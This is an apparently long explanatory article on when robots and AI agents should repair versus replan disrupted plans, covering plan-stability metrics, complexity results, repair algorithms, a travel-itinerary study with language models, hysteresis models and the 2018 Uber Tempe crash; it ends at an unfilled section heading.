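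### Good scores for bad planners

A planner that never changes its plan, like the robot that ended up against the corridor wall, gets a perfect score on every measure that compares new plans with old ones. A plan-change score therefore means little without a measure of task success. Song and colleagues report TPC together with trajectory error and collision rate. On the full nuScenes driving test, MomAD had a better TPC than its closest rival, SparseDrive (0.54 m against 0.57 m), but a slightly worse collision rate (0.09% against 0.08%).

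Averaging plan change only over successful cases creates another problem, because a method that solves only easy cases will seem to need few changes. Yuan and colleagues therefore also compare pairs of methods on the cases both solved. The gap barely changed in one such comparison, where full replanning made 6.8 edits on average and repair made one.

The measures also count necessary changes as faults. When the east lift breaks down, any workable plan has to differ from the old one. A fairer score would subtract the smallest change that makes the plan work again:

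excess change = d(P, P′) − min d(P, X), over all workable plans X.

If switching lifts is the smallest possible repair, with a distance of 2, a new plan at a distance of 10 has an excess of 8. Yuan and colleagues describe the least-changed workable plan as an ideal, but none of the methods they tested is guaranteed to find it. Finding that plan can take a lot of computation. It may also be slow to carry out, so the excess should be reported alongside how long the new plan takes.

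Sorting the changes by cause is often easier. Suppose three planners each replan 100 times, and 10 of those replans follow an event that makes the old plan unworkable. Each change has an action-set distance of 2.

| Planner | Changes after the 10 events | Changes in the other 90 replans | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes only when necessary | 10 | 0 | 0.2 |
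| Wavers | 10 | 30 | 0.8 |

The useless planner ranks first by average distance. The two middle columns show that it missed every event, and that the wavering planner made 30 changes without an external cause.

By Howard's definitions, churn and flip-flopping both occur when nothing relevant in the world has changed. In flip-flopping, the first step alternates between two near-equal options. Researchers can test for both in a simulator by freezing the world and letting the planner replan repeatedly. If the plan changes even when the planner receives identical input each time, the planner itself is the cause. Howard's examples include rounding errors and the order in which a search program happens to store equally good options. If the plan changes only when the sensors take fresh readings of the frozen world, the cause is measurement noise.

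Nobody can hold a real robot's environment fixed, but a log of its past plans still shows when it returns to an earlier one. If the robot switches from the east lift to the west lift and back, each change has a distance of 2, while the distance between the first and third plans is zero. Frequent returns suggest wavering, though a lift that keeps breaking down would also cause them.

No measure of distance can determine whether a change matters to someone. Moving a handover from 10:00 to 10:20 and moving it from the hatch to reception each count as one edit, but only the people waiting know which is worse. Designers can give each arrangement a weight and add up the weights of the arrangements that the new plan breaks, provided they first ask those people how much each arrangement matters.

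Some changes without an external cause are also worth making. With another second of search, a planner may find a route that is three minutes faster, even though nothing in the building has moved. If the log records the predicted travel time of the old and new routes at every change, researchers can tell this improvement from churn.

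## Repairing a plan or starting afresh

Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, proved that in the worst case, repairing a plan takes no less work than making a new one, even though the agent already has part of the answer. They used a simple planning language in which a state is a list of facts, and each action makes some facts true and others false. The repair problem is to find a plan that solves the new problem and keeps at least k steps of the old plan. If k is zero, this is ordinary planning, so a method that made repair easy in every case would also make planning easy in every case.

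Real disturbances are often small, so Nebel and Koehler also considered old and new goals that differ by a single fact. This restriction doesn't make the worst case easier either. An agent that could always adjust a plan quickly for one more goal could solve any planning problem quickly by starting with no goals and an empty plan, then adding the goals one at a time. Planning is hard in general, so some of these adjustments must be hard, even if the agent may discard as much of the old plan as it likes.

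Repair can be harder than planning from scratch if the agent has to keep as many old steps as possible. Nebel and Koehler found problems for which making a new plan takes polynomial time (the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size), while this "conservative" repair is NP-complete. No known method solves every NP-complete problem in polynomial time. The extra difficulty comes from choosing which steps to keep. A plan of 20 steps has over a million subsets, and to be sure that it has kept as many steps as possible, the agent has to rule out every subset larger than the one it keeps.

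### Why repair usually takes less work anyway

In experiments by Fox and colleagues, a repair method based on the planner LPG could produce plans faster than replanning did, and the new plans were closer to the old ones. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) reports that in a transport domain called DriverLog-Time, repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions, while replanning changed 66.0%. In some cases, only 15–20% of the original plan survived replanning. The advantage of repair grew with the size of the problem.

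The two results are compatible because the proof covers the worst case, and typical cases can be easier. If one truck is in the wrong place, most of a delivery plan still works, and a search that starts from the old plan has only a few faults to fix. A single changed fact ruins the whole plan only in unusual problems.

Fox and colleagues' method starts from the old plan and keeps whatever steps remain after the search. It doesn't have to keep as many steps as possible, so it avoids the extra work that makes conservative repair so hard. Nebel and Koehler considered this a reasonable way to use an old plan, and pointed out that their proofs don't rule out that it saves work in some situations. In their view, keeping as many steps as possible makes sense only if dropping a planned step has a disadvantage of its own.

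The method that Fox and colleagues tested could handle a disturbance only before the first action. Goldman and colleagues extended it to repair plans partway through execution, and compared it with their own repair method and with replanning. On more than 700 problems from three domains, repair again generally took less computation than replanning and changed the plans less.

### Finding the closest plan that works

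A repair method that keeps whatever parts of the old plan survive its search may change more than necessary. *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* (Saetti and Scala, 2022) presented the first method guaranteed to find the workable plan closest to the old one. It translates the repair problem into an ordinary planning problem with special action costs, so any planner that minimises total cost can solve it.

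The new plan gets a penalty of 1 for each action that wasn't in the old plan and 1 for each old step it leaves out. Reused steps add nothing. The total penalty is the action-set distance between the two plans, so the plan with the lowest total is also the closest to the old one. Swapping the east lift for the west lift, for example, adds 2.

The translation adds only a few facts and actions for each old step, but solving the translated problem can still take a long time. In later tests on problems from a 2018 planning competition, random actions changed the starting state before the planners began. With planners that guarantee an optimal answer, one or two random actions generally left repair solving more problems than replanning, but five left it solving fewer. When little of the old plan is still useful, trying to reuse it probably slows the search.

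The plan closest to the original can be a poor one. A planner that scores plans by how many actions they change, instead of by the usual measures such as travel time, will prefer a twenty-minute route that changes two actions to a five-minute route that changes four.

### Repairing a hierarchy of tasks

A planner that breaks large tasks into smaller ones can often confine a repair to one part of the plan. A robot's task "deliver the samples" might consist of "get to the basement" and "hand over the samples", and "get to the basement" might consist of "go to the east lift" and "ride down". If the east lift is out of service, the robot looks for another way to get to the basement and leaves the handover unchanged. If there is no other way, it moves up a level and reconsiders the whole delivery.

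*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* tests three programs that repair such plans. IPyHOPPER works roughly as above, then simulates the rest of the plan and repairs any later failure in the same way. SHOPFIXER, by Goldman and colleagues, also records which action supplies each condition a later step needs, so it can find the first step that a disturbance affects and skip back over decisions unrelated to the failure. REWRITE solves the whole problem again from the original starting point and forces the new plan to begin with the actions the agent has already carried out, but doesn't try to preserve the rest of the old plan.

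One of these programs can sometimes repair a plan that another can't. In one test, a satellite has calibrated an instrument and pointed it at a target when the instrument loses its calibration. IPyHOPPER and SHOPFIXER calibrate it again. REWRITE finds no solution, because its new plan must begin with the actions already carried out, and the planner's task descriptions allow a second calibration only after an observation. REWRITE can also solve some problems that the other two can't.

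The researchers ran each problem 50 times with a random disturbance and a five-minute limit. IPyHOPPER and SHOPFIXER repaired every satellite plan, and IPyHOPPER was slightly faster on average because it does less bookkeeping. SHOPFIXER's extra bookkeeping was more useful on large problems. On the last and largest of the 20 planetary-rover problems, SHOPFIXER repaired all the plans, while IPyHOPPER repaired 36%.

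REWRITE was usually the slowest because it repeats so much work. However, the researchers had to write their own version, and they warn that REWRITE's inventors hadn't yet tried to make it efficient.

### Repairing and replanning travel itineraries

Yuan and colleagues compared repair with replanning on a task closer to what language-model agents do. In their study from September 2026, a traveller has accepted an itinerary and then a flight, hotel or attraction becomes unavailable. They tested three approaches:

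- For full replanning, a language model extracts the traveller's requirements from the request, and a constraint solver called Z3 builds a new itinerary without trying to preserve the old one.
- For repair, they used IPyHOPPER, which doesn't need a language model.
- For local editing, a language model adds, replaces or deletes items in the old itinerary.

They ran full replanning and local editing with each of three language models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Flash.

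Of the 500 cases with a single disruption, 375 still had a valid itinerary. In the other 125, the traveller required a hotel that was no longer available, so the correct answer was to report that the request couldn't be met. Another 200 cases had a compound disruption, in which two or three items became unavailable at once, and all of these had a solution. The table gives the overall success rate and, for successful revisions, the average number of edits and share of slots preserved.

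| Method | Single: success | Edits | Slots kept | Compound: success | Edits | Slots kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning, Gemini | 97.0% | 6.6 | 65% | 93.0% | 9.1 | 57% |
| Replanning, DeepSeek | 84.6% | 6.6 | 65% | 85.5% | 9.1 | 57% |
| Replanning, Qwen | 91.0% | 6.6 | 65% | 84.0% | 9.0 | 57% |
| Repair, IPyHOPPER | 96.8% | 1.0 | 93% | 89.0% | 2.2 | 87% |
| Editing, Gemini | 87.8% | 1.0 | 93% | 67.0% | 2.1 | 86% |
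| Editing, DeepSeek | 88.6% | 1.0 | 92% | 75.5% | 2.2 | 87% |
| Editing, Qwen | 67.0% | 1.0 | 92% | 67.0% | 2.2 | 86% |

On single disruptions, replanning with Gemini succeeded in 485 cases and repair in 484, but replanning made six to seven times as many edits. Repair made few unnecessary changes. In the compound cases, an average of 2.25 items were removed, and successful repairs made an average of 2.23 edits.

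Replanning with Gemini did better on compound disruptions, with 186 successes to repair's 178. The two methods tied when a hotel became unavailable together with either a flight or an attraction. When a flight and an attraction became unavailable, replanning succeeded on 44 of 50 cases and repair on 41. When all three became unavailable, replanning succeeded on 46 and repair on 41. This fits the idea that starting afresh works better when more of the plan is broken, but a difference of eight cases is weak evidence for it. Both methods succeeded on 167 cases, so replanning alone succeeded on 19 and repair alone on 11. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 20% of the time.

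IPyHOPPER also ran out of time in 12 of its 22 failures, so a longer limit might have closed the gap. Its median time on compound cases was 2.3 seconds, but some cases ran to the 300-second limit and raised the mean to 20 seconds. With DeepSeek or Qwen, replanning succeeded less often than repair on both single and compound cases.

An agent also has to recognise when to give up. With DeepSeek, replanning found a valid itinerary in 338 of the 375 solvable single cases, and local editing found one in 318. But replanning correctly refused only 85 of the 125 impossible requests, while local editing refused all of them, so local editing has the higher overall score with that model.

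Local editing made few edits but still took a lot of computation. On single disruptions, it used about 19,000 to 24,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) per case. Replanning needed one call to the language model and at most about 1,400 tokens, because the Z3 solver did most of the computation.

The study doesn't establish that replanning always changes so much. Z3 was not set up to favour the old flights and hotels, and a version that penalised changes might have kept more of them. The methods also differed in their search limits and in the options they could consider, so the differences in their results may not be due only to the scope of the revision. Every disruption came before the trip began, so the study didn't cover travellers who were already partway through a plan.

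### A threshold in the depth of damage

Yuan and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every respect. Tewari (November 2026) tries to derive when each option is best. The paper is theoretical and includes no experiments with agents. Tewari ran about 1.6 million numerical checks and found no violations, but these test the algebra, not the assumptions. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI, and discloses that the paper's themes could affect the value of investments the author may hold.

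In the model, a disruption breaks part of a plan, and the depth of damage d is the share of the remaining actions that the agent has to recheck. The agent then has three options, with these payoffs:

- repair: V − q(d) − c(d) − σa(d)
- replan: V − C − σA
- abandon: W

V is the value of the best plan still available, and W is what the agent gets by giving up, for example by handing the task to a person. A repaired plan may be worse than the best one by an amount q(d). The losses from computation and delay are c(d) for repair and C for replanning. The distance from the old plan is a(d) for the repaired plan and A for the replanned one. σ is the penalty per unit of distance, which represents the trouble that a changed plan causes to people who approved the old one or agents that rely on it.

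As the damage gets deeper, the payoff of repair falls because q, c and a all rise. The payoff of replanning stays the same, since the agent is discarding the old plan anyway. The two payoffs can therefore cross only once. Below the level of damage where they cross, the agent should repair the plan, and above it, replan, provided that a new plan is worth more than giving up.

Tewari's baseline example has 30 remaining actions, with V = 40, C = 3 and A = 24. For repair, q(d) = 8d^1.5, c(d) = 6d^1.2 and a(d) = 7.5d. If changing the plan is free, the threshold is about 0.32. If each changed action costs 0.25, it is about 0.65. For damage of 0.5, which is between the two, the payoffs are:

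| Option | σ = 0 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 34.6 | 33.6 | 33.4 |
| Replan | 37.0 | 31.0 | 29.8 |
| Abandon (W = 30) | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

The penalty hardly affects the value of repair, which changes fewer than four actions, but it lowers the value of replanning by 6 when σ is 0.25. When σ is 0.3, replanning is worth less than giving up at every depth of damage, so the agent should repair its plan up to a depth of about 0.69 and abandon the goal beyond that. When σ is about 0.67 or above, repair beats replanning at every depth, and the agent only has to choose between repairing and giving up.

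These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real agent. Tewari compares the model with earlier experiments, though. If the effort of repair grows with the damaged part of a plan and the effort of replanning grows with the whole plan, the threshold usually rises for larger plans, as the findings of Fox and colleagues suggest. The travel study also fits, since replanning did better only when the damage was deep and the replanner was good. But Tewari placed the travel results on the model's map by judgement, without fitting any parameters, so the match is suggestive at most.

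### How dependencies spread damage

One broken action can force an agent to recheck many others. If the robot can't collect the samples, it can't deliver them either, and it can't bring back the empty sample box. Tewari counts every action that depends on the broken one, directly or through other actions. If each of the n actions is equally likely to break, the average number to recheck, including the broken action itself, is

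1 + R/n,

where R is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other.

When an action breaks, the agent has to recheck it and every later action that depends on it, directly or indirectly. In a chain of 12 actions, where each depends on the one before, that means rechecking all 12 if the first one breaks but only one if the last one does, for an average of 6.5. If the same 12 actions form three separate chains of four, the average is 2.5.

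How actions depend on each other can change the best response to the same event. With the baseline costs and free changes to the plan, the threshold is 0.32, so the agent should replan if it has to recheck at least 4 of the 12 actions. That means replanning if any of the first nine actions in the single chain breaks, but in the three chains, only if the first action of a chain breaks. A planner choosing between two equally good plans therefore has a reason to prefer the one with fewer dependencies.

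The formula often overstates the damage. When the robot takes the west lift instead of the east lift, it still ends up in the basement, and the later steps work as before. By Tewari's count, the robot has to recheck all of those steps, but this may take only a moment and change nothing. The count equals the real damage only if no other action can replace the broken one.

### When to measure the damage

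In the cases so far, the agent knew how deep the damage was. Often it has to find out by checking the remaining steps or running a simulation. Tewari also works out when such a check is worth the effort. The check can help only if its result could change the agent's decision.

Suppose changing the plan carries no penalty, and the agent thinks that depths of 0.1 (mild) and 0.6 (severe) are equally likely. With the baseline costs, repair is worth 39.4 in the mild case and 33.0 in the severe one, an average of 36.2. Replanning is worth 37 in both cases, so an agent that can't check the depth should replan. An agent that checks first can repair the mild damage and replan after the severe damage, for an average of 38.2. The check is worthwhile if it costs less than about 1.2.

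If the likely depths are 0.4 and 0.8 instead, replanning is better in both cases, so the check is worth nothing. Always replanning is then optimal, as long as a new plan is worth more than giving up. This rule makes sense for an agent whose disruptions are nearly always severe, but an agent that faces both small and large failures would do better to check before deciding.

### If replanning were free

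Language models are making it easier to produce new plans, so Tewari considers what happens as C approaches zero. If σ is zero, the threshold also approaches zero, because even a small repair takes some work and leaves the plan slightly worse than the best one. The agent should then replan after every disturbance. If other people or agents rely on the plan, σ is positive and the threshold stays above zero, so Tewari concludes that their reliance is the only reason to keep a plan when replanning takes no effort.

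The penalty for changing an action must be higher, however, when replanning takes fewer resources. In the baseline example with damage of 0.5, repair beats replanning if the penalty is at least 0.12 per changed action. If replanning takes no resources, that threshold rises to 0.27. A design with no penalty or a fixed one will therefore replan more and more often as planning becomes less resource-intensive.

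The model's conclusion assumes that replanning always finds the best plan available. In an extension of the model, Tewari lets replanning fail with some probability. If it fails 10% of the time, repair always works, and giving up is worth 20, then free replanning is no better than reliable replanning at a cost of 2. The same formulas then give a threshold of about 0.24, even if nobody else cares about the plan. A 10% failure rate is realistic for current systems. In the travel study, replanning with Qwen failed in 11% of the solvable single cases.

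Tewari also notes that the result depends on repair using some resources or making the plan worse. If an agent can fix shallow damage without either, it has no reason to prefer a new plan.

An agent can also have its own reasons to stick to a plan, such as the time lost in switching lifts or a non-refundable ticket. If a planner included all these costs in the value of the new plan, Tewari's conclusion would still hold. But planners often leave them out, and so undervalue the old plan. Tewari's model also assumes that the plan is already broken, so it doesn't cover a robot that keeps switching between two working routes because its estimates are noisy. Tewari treats repeated disruptions separately, and in that case keeping a slightly outdated plan for a while can be best because each revision has a cost.

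Tewari recommends penalizing every revision for how far it departs from the old plan, with a larger penalty the more the change burdens other people. That would discourage needless changes, but in the warehouse experiment, the plans most similar to the old ones generally broke the most commitments. An agent that knows which commitments others rely on should therefore be penalized for breaking those, rather than for departing from the old plan.

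## Switching costs and hysteresis

If changing lifts takes the hospital robot six seconds, or 0.10 minutes, it should change only when the other route saves more than that. Suppose the robot is heading for the right-hand lift and the left route turns out to be 0.05 minutes faster. It should carry on to the right, even though it would go left if it were choosing afresh. A robot already heading left should carry on to the left. As long as neither route leads by more than 0.10 minutes, the best choice depends on the plan the robot already has. This dependence is called hysteresis.

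### The value of waiting

Firms behave similarly. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that they don't invest as soon as a price rises above long-run average cost, and that they stay in business for long periods while making operating losses. Both behaviors seem to contradict standard theory, but Dixit points out that waiting has value because time brings more information about a project's prospects.

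The same is true of the two lifts. Suppose the right route currently looks 8 seconds faster and switching takes 6. By the time the robot reaches the junction, the queues will have moved, and the right route will be either 20 seconds faster or 4 seconds slower, with equal probability. A robot that switches now gains 2 seconds on average. A robot that waits will switch only if the right route is 20 seconds faster, which gains it 14 seconds half the time, or 7 on average. Switching immediately is therefore the worse choice, even though the expected saving exceeds the time switching takes.

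Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, calculates how large the lead should be for a firm whose selling price follows a random walk. Suppose a product costs 1 to make, entering the market costs 4 per unit of yearly output, leaving is free, interest is 2.5% a year, and the price typically moves by about 10% a year. If the price were fixed forever, the firm should enter above 1.10 and leave below 1. With the moving price, the model's thresholds are about 1.47 for entry and 0.77 for exit. At a price of 1.20, the firm should therefore stay in the market if it is already there and stay out if it is not.

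A brief rise in the price to 1.50 can therefore lead a firm to enter the market and stay after the price returns to 1.20. Dixit (1991), in *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis*, calls this a permanent effect of a temporary shift and shows that it matters even when decisions are only slightly costly to reverse.

For a robot, the argument holds only while waiting is cheap, as it is in a corridor that both routes share.

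### Tolerate, repair, rebuild

Plans often deteriorate through a series of small disruptions. Tewari models this with a mismatch x, which measures how badly the plan fits the world, and a patch debt y, which counts the repairs since the agent last made a fresh plan. Both raise the cost of each period of execution. In each period, a shock may increase the mismatch. The agent can then continue, repair the plan (which removes the mismatch but adds one to the patch debt), replan (which removes both) or abandon the goal.

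Tewari proves that if every revision has some minimum cost, there is a range of small mismatches for which the agent should do nothing, unless it should have given up at the start. As patch debt builds up, replanning eventually becomes better than repair, provided the debt can grow burdensome enough to outweigh the extra cost of a new plan. Otherwise, the agent may do best to keep patching forever.

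In Tewari's example, a shock adds 0.2 to the mismatch in a quarter of all periods. A mismatch of x costs 2x^1.5 per period, and each past repair adds 0.09 per period. A repair costs about 0.35 + 0.71x and a new plan costs 3.8, including the penalties for changing the plan. The table compares the average cost per period of several policies using these figures, but does not discount later costs as Tewari does.

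| Repairs before each new plan | Revise after every shock | After every second shock | After every third shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

Under the best policy in the table, the planner ignores the first shock in each pair and revises its plan after the second. It repairs the plan in two successive revisions and makes a new plan in the next. Responding to every shock raises the total cost by about 19%, even with the best number of repairs, and so does waiting for a third shock.

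Tewari also solved the model for randomly drawn parameters. Raising the cost of revision widened the band in 23 of 25 cases and never narrowed it. More frequent shocks widened it in 22 of 25. A repaired plan doesn't last long when shocks are frequent, so a prompt repair is worth less and the agent tolerates larger problems. The model assumes that patch debt grows, but a repair that tidies up the plan could reduce it.

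### Rules for keeping a plan

A robot rarely knows its costs well enough to solve such a model, so designers use simpler rules.

The switching margin is how much better a new plan must appear than the current one before the robot adopts it. The left lift route is 0.02 minutes faster than the right, and each estimate is off by at most 0.03 minutes, so the left route can appear at most 0.08 minutes faster and the right at most 0.04. With a margin of 0.10 minutes, these errors can never cause a switch, so the robot that changed its route 34 times in 100 replans no longer changes it.

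The margin may also make the robot miss a real improvement. If the right route became 0.15 minutes faster, estimation errors could make it appear only 0.09 minutes faster, and the robot would stay on the left route. The largest lead it can miss is the margin plus the estimation error, 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16 minutes, or about ten seconds. It will keep missing a lead that large only if the errors persist. If the errors are independent from one replan to the next, one of the next few replans will almost certainly show a lead above 0.10 minutes.

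A measured lead above 0.06 always reflects a real gain, but that gain may be smaller than the six seconds the switch takes. To guarantee a net gain, the margin must equal the switching cost plus the estimation error, which is again 0.16.

For each comparison, the robot has to rescore its old plan from its present position with the latest information. If it used the travel time it calculated ten minutes ago, it would miss that the lift has since broken down. The margin can also be a percentage of the remaining travel time, but it then shrinks as the robot nears its goal. A 1% margin is 0.10 minutes when ten minutes remain but only 0.01 minutes when one minute remains, which noise can easily exceed.

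A minimum dwell time prevents the planner from switching again for a fixed period after each switch. If the robot has to keep each new choice for at least ten replans, it changes its route about 8 times in 100 replans instead of 34. But it also spends about 43% of its time on the slower route instead of 22%, because the rule applies to bad choices as well as good ones.

A commitment window requires the robot to carry out the first few steps of any plan it adopts. Howard suggests that a robot choosing between two corridors should commit to one until it is some way inside. By then, its progress has usually made that corridor the better choice. A commitment window resembles a greater execution depth, except that the robot keeps checking for reasons to abandon the plan.

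Designers can also put a penalty on plan change inside the optimiser, which then minimises

cost of the new plan + λ × distance from the old plan.

If changing lifts changes two actions and λ is 0.05 minutes per action, the penalty is equivalent to a margin of 0.10 minutes. With more options, a penalty is more flexible than a margin because the optimiser can search for a plan that brings most of the benefit with few changes. The penalty's effect also depends on how distance is measured. A penalty on the squared distance between trajectories is 10,000 times larger for a 1 m jump to the other side of the pillar than for a 1 cm adjustment. But it also lets the plan shift gradually, since a hundred shifts of 1 cm together incur only a hundredth of the penalty for the single jump.

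Smoothing averages the estimates before the robot compares them, and some learned policies have it built in. An exponential moving average might combine 80% of the previous average with 20% of the latest estimate. If the errors are independent, this cuts the typical error to a third, as much as averaging nine estimates. A breakdown that adds four minutes to a route immediately changes the average by 0.8 minutes, well above a margin of 0.10. But a real lead of 0.12 minutes takes nine rounds to pass the same margin.

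### Why frequent measurement makes noise more dangerous

Tuna and colleagues look for a controller that is "open-minded but not easily swayed", meaning it responds quickly to large changes but ignores moderate noise. They first prove that, near an obstacle, any rule that uses only the current measurement can fail because of small errors.

Suppose the robot moves less than a distance δ between measurements, and its rule takes it past the pillar on the left from some points and on the right from others. Near the boundary between these two regions, a point x from which the robot goes left can be less than δ from a point z from which it goes right. If the robot is at x, a measurement error smaller than δ can make the controller read z, so the robot makes the move meant for z.

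If the move takes the robot to a right point, it has crossed the boundary in a step shorter than δ, so it is still within δ of the boundary. If the robot is still at a left point, a robot that made the same move from z would now be at a right point less than δ away, so the boundary runs between them. Either way, another small error can keep the robot near the boundary at the next step. With a long enough run of such errors, the robot either never gets past the pillar or crashes into it.

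The error needed therefore shrinks with δ as the robot measures more often. This problem doesn't arise when the robot has a single target and no obstacle. Tuna and colleagues show that the robot then ends up within a distance of the target proportional to the largest error, however often it measures.

A simple remedy is to carry out several actions before measuring again, which moves the robot away from the boundary, but the robot then responds late when conditions really change.

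### Two controllers that remember

Tuna and colleagues propose two versions of MPC that measure at every step but take their earlier choices into account. MPC with memory stores the next M actions of its plan. At each step, it does the following:

1. It finds the best plan overall, with cost V.
2. It finds the best plan that begins with the M stored actions, with cost W.
3. If W ≤ μV, it carries out the first stored action and adds a new one to the end of the list. Otherwise, it adopts the best plan and stores the next M actions of that plan.

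The constant μ is greater than 1. If μ is 1.4, the controller keeps its stored actions unless they make the plan's cost more than 40% higher than that of the best plan. In effect, the controller has a commitment window that it can break when the gain from switching exceeds a margin.

MPC with logic gives each mode its own cost function and records which mode is in use. At the pillar, one function could rule out passing on the right and the other could rule out passing on the left. The controller switches modes only if the cost of the best plan in the current mode is more than μ times the cost of the best plan in any mode.

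Without noise, both controllers converge exponentially to the goal if the horizon is long enough. Tuna and colleagues argue less formally that both tolerate more noise than standard MPC, and they describe their findings as preliminary. In MPC with logic, a larger μ increases noise tolerance or leaves it unchanged, but it can slow convergence, and too large a value can make a system "obstinate rather than decisive". In MPC with memory, raising μ or M doesn't always help, so designers have to find suitable values for each system.

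For example, a pendulum that has to swing up and balance can reach the top clockwise or anticlockwise, and standard MPC is vulnerable to small errors near the states where the better direction changes. MPC with logic treats the upright positions at 0° and 360° as separate targets, although they are physically the same, so the controller can keep track of which way it was going. The controller's tolerance to noise then depends on μ instead of the sampling rate.

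They tested the method more thoroughly on a simulated vehicle that approaches an obstacle at constant speed and, at each step, also moves up or down at the same speed. The obstacle extends 0.5 units above and below the centre line, and the vehicle starts 1.5 units in front of it. The vehicle's height sensor can be off by up to 0.8 units, so a reading can easily place it on the wrong side of the centre line. The cost functions are e^y for one direction and e^−y for the other, where y is the height, so their ratio reaches μ at a height of s/2, where s = ln μ. The vehicle therefore reverses only when it appears to be more than s/2 on the wrong side of the centre line.

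The table shows the number of crashes in 50,000 runs and the average number of reversals per run, for three distances between measurements.

| Width of band, s | Crashes at 0.1 | Reversals | Crashes at 0.01 | Reversals | Crashes at 0.001 | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,110 | 2.61 | 5,927 | 26.1 | 6,125 | 263 |
| 0.5 | 1,575 | 1.13 | 2,549 | 10.0 | 2,638 | 101 |
| 1.0 | 47 | 0.46 | 241 | 2.05 | 298 | 17.7 |
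| 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.54 |

Without hysteresis, measuring a hundred times as often produced about a hundred times as many reversals and 20% more crashes. With a band of 1.5, the vehicle never crashed and reversed about once every two to four runs. That band corresponds to a μ of about 4.5, a far larger margin than a robot would need when choosing between two nearly equal lifts with small errors.

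With a wide band, the vehicle also has to start avoiding the obstacle earlier. Tuna and colleagues state that errors of up to s/2 can't cause a crash if the vehicle starts more than (1 + s)/2 in front of the obstacle. In the worst case, the vehicle is s/2 below the centre line when the first reading sends it upwards, so it has to climb s/2 plus the upper half of the obstacle.

In the paper's last example, the obstacle moves sideways to block the vehicle, always one step behind. Under standard MPC, the vehicle starts to the right and the obstacle follows, which makes the left the better side. The vehicle turns back, the obstacle follows again, and the vehicle never reaches its target. MPC with memory, with five stored actions and a μ of 1.4, keeps the vehicle going right until it has passed the obstacle.

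### Detecting a wavering robot

Hysteresis delays the response to some real changes, so a designer may want to apply it only when a robot is wavering. Howard catalogues 14 such faults for a robot that moves between the cells of a grid. Each fault has a detector that checks a sliding window of recent steps and a remedy that starts when the detector fires. The table covers five of them.

| Fault | What the detector looks for | Main remedy |
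|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop | First steps that alternate A, B, A, B while the two best plans differ in cost by no more than 1–3% | Keep the previous first step and commit to the next few |
| Plan churn | Many replans that rewrite the first steps for negligible gain | Require a margin and carry out the first steps of each accepted plan |
| Loop | Positions that repeat every two or three moves with little progress | Forbid the robot to undo its last move, then commit to a way out |
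| Paralysis | Many rounds of planning without a move or a new observation | Take the best safe step after a fixed wait |
| Policy oscillation | Changes of route that follow changes in the robot's priorities instead of the map | Smooth the priorities and use two thresholds |

A planner can use two thresholds to switch between plans, much as a thermostat does to turn heating on and off. Suppose a robot gives more weight to risk after a near miss, and the weight then fades. It could choose the safe route when the weight rises above 0.6 and return to the short route only when the weight falls below 0.4. Fluctuations between 0.4 and 0.6 would then not change its route.

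A loop can arise without any noise. Howard gives the example of a robot that always moves to the neighbouring cell with the lowest danger score. It is in cell A, which scores 0.1. The neighbouring cells score 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, so it moves to the 0.3 cell. That cell's other neighbours score 0.4, so the robot moves back to A and repeats these two moves forever. Forbidding it to undo its last move breaks the loop.

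These remedies resemble established methods, but Howard reports no tests of them. The paper's only simulation concerns the opposite problem, in which a robot keeps avoiding a good route for too long.

### Sticking too long

In Howard's simulation, an agent searches a 10 × 10 grid for food. When it finds a food cell empty or poisoned, it adds penalties to nearby cells, which influence its later plans. In one case, the penalties made up 40% of the planned cost, and the agent took 12 moves to reach food that was 10 moves away. It could see the whole grid and never switched plans along the way, but the penalties from its past experience led it to take the longer route.

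A switching margin can also keep a robot on its current route too long if the robot compares that route with its own recent travel time instead of with the alternative. Suppose two routes are tied, the margin is 0.10 minutes, and the chosen route becomes 0.05 minutes slower every minute. If the robot only checks how much its route has slowed over the last minute, the change never exceeds the margin. If it compares its route with the alternative, the gap exceeds the margin in the third minute.

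The comparison should also leave out effort the robot can't recover. If a robot has travelled 200 m towards the east lift, the planner should ignore that distance and consider only how far the robot still has to go and how much effort a switch would take from its current position.

### The delay in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), part of the problem was that the software discarded her tracking history each time it reclassified her, so it could no longer use her earlier positions to predict where she was going.

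The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before, according to Smart Cities Dive. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* describes a feature called "action suppression", which then delayed planned braking for one second and alerted the human operator. Uber's engineers had added it to prevent extreme manoeuvres after false alarms. The operator was watching a video and began to brake only after the impact, Fortune (2019) reports.

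The NTSB gave the distracted operator as the probable cause of the crash and also criticised Uber's safety management, but the software had flaws too. It discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it changed her label, and keeping them would have been a useful form of smoothing. The one-second wait acted like a dwell time and applied even to an emergency stop. In one second, a car at 60 km/h covers about 17 m, and hard braking at 7 m/s² would slow it by about 25 km/h.

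Uber later enabled automatic emergency stops, according to Short (2019). Fortune reports that the company told the NTSB its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact.

### Letting emergencies past the margin

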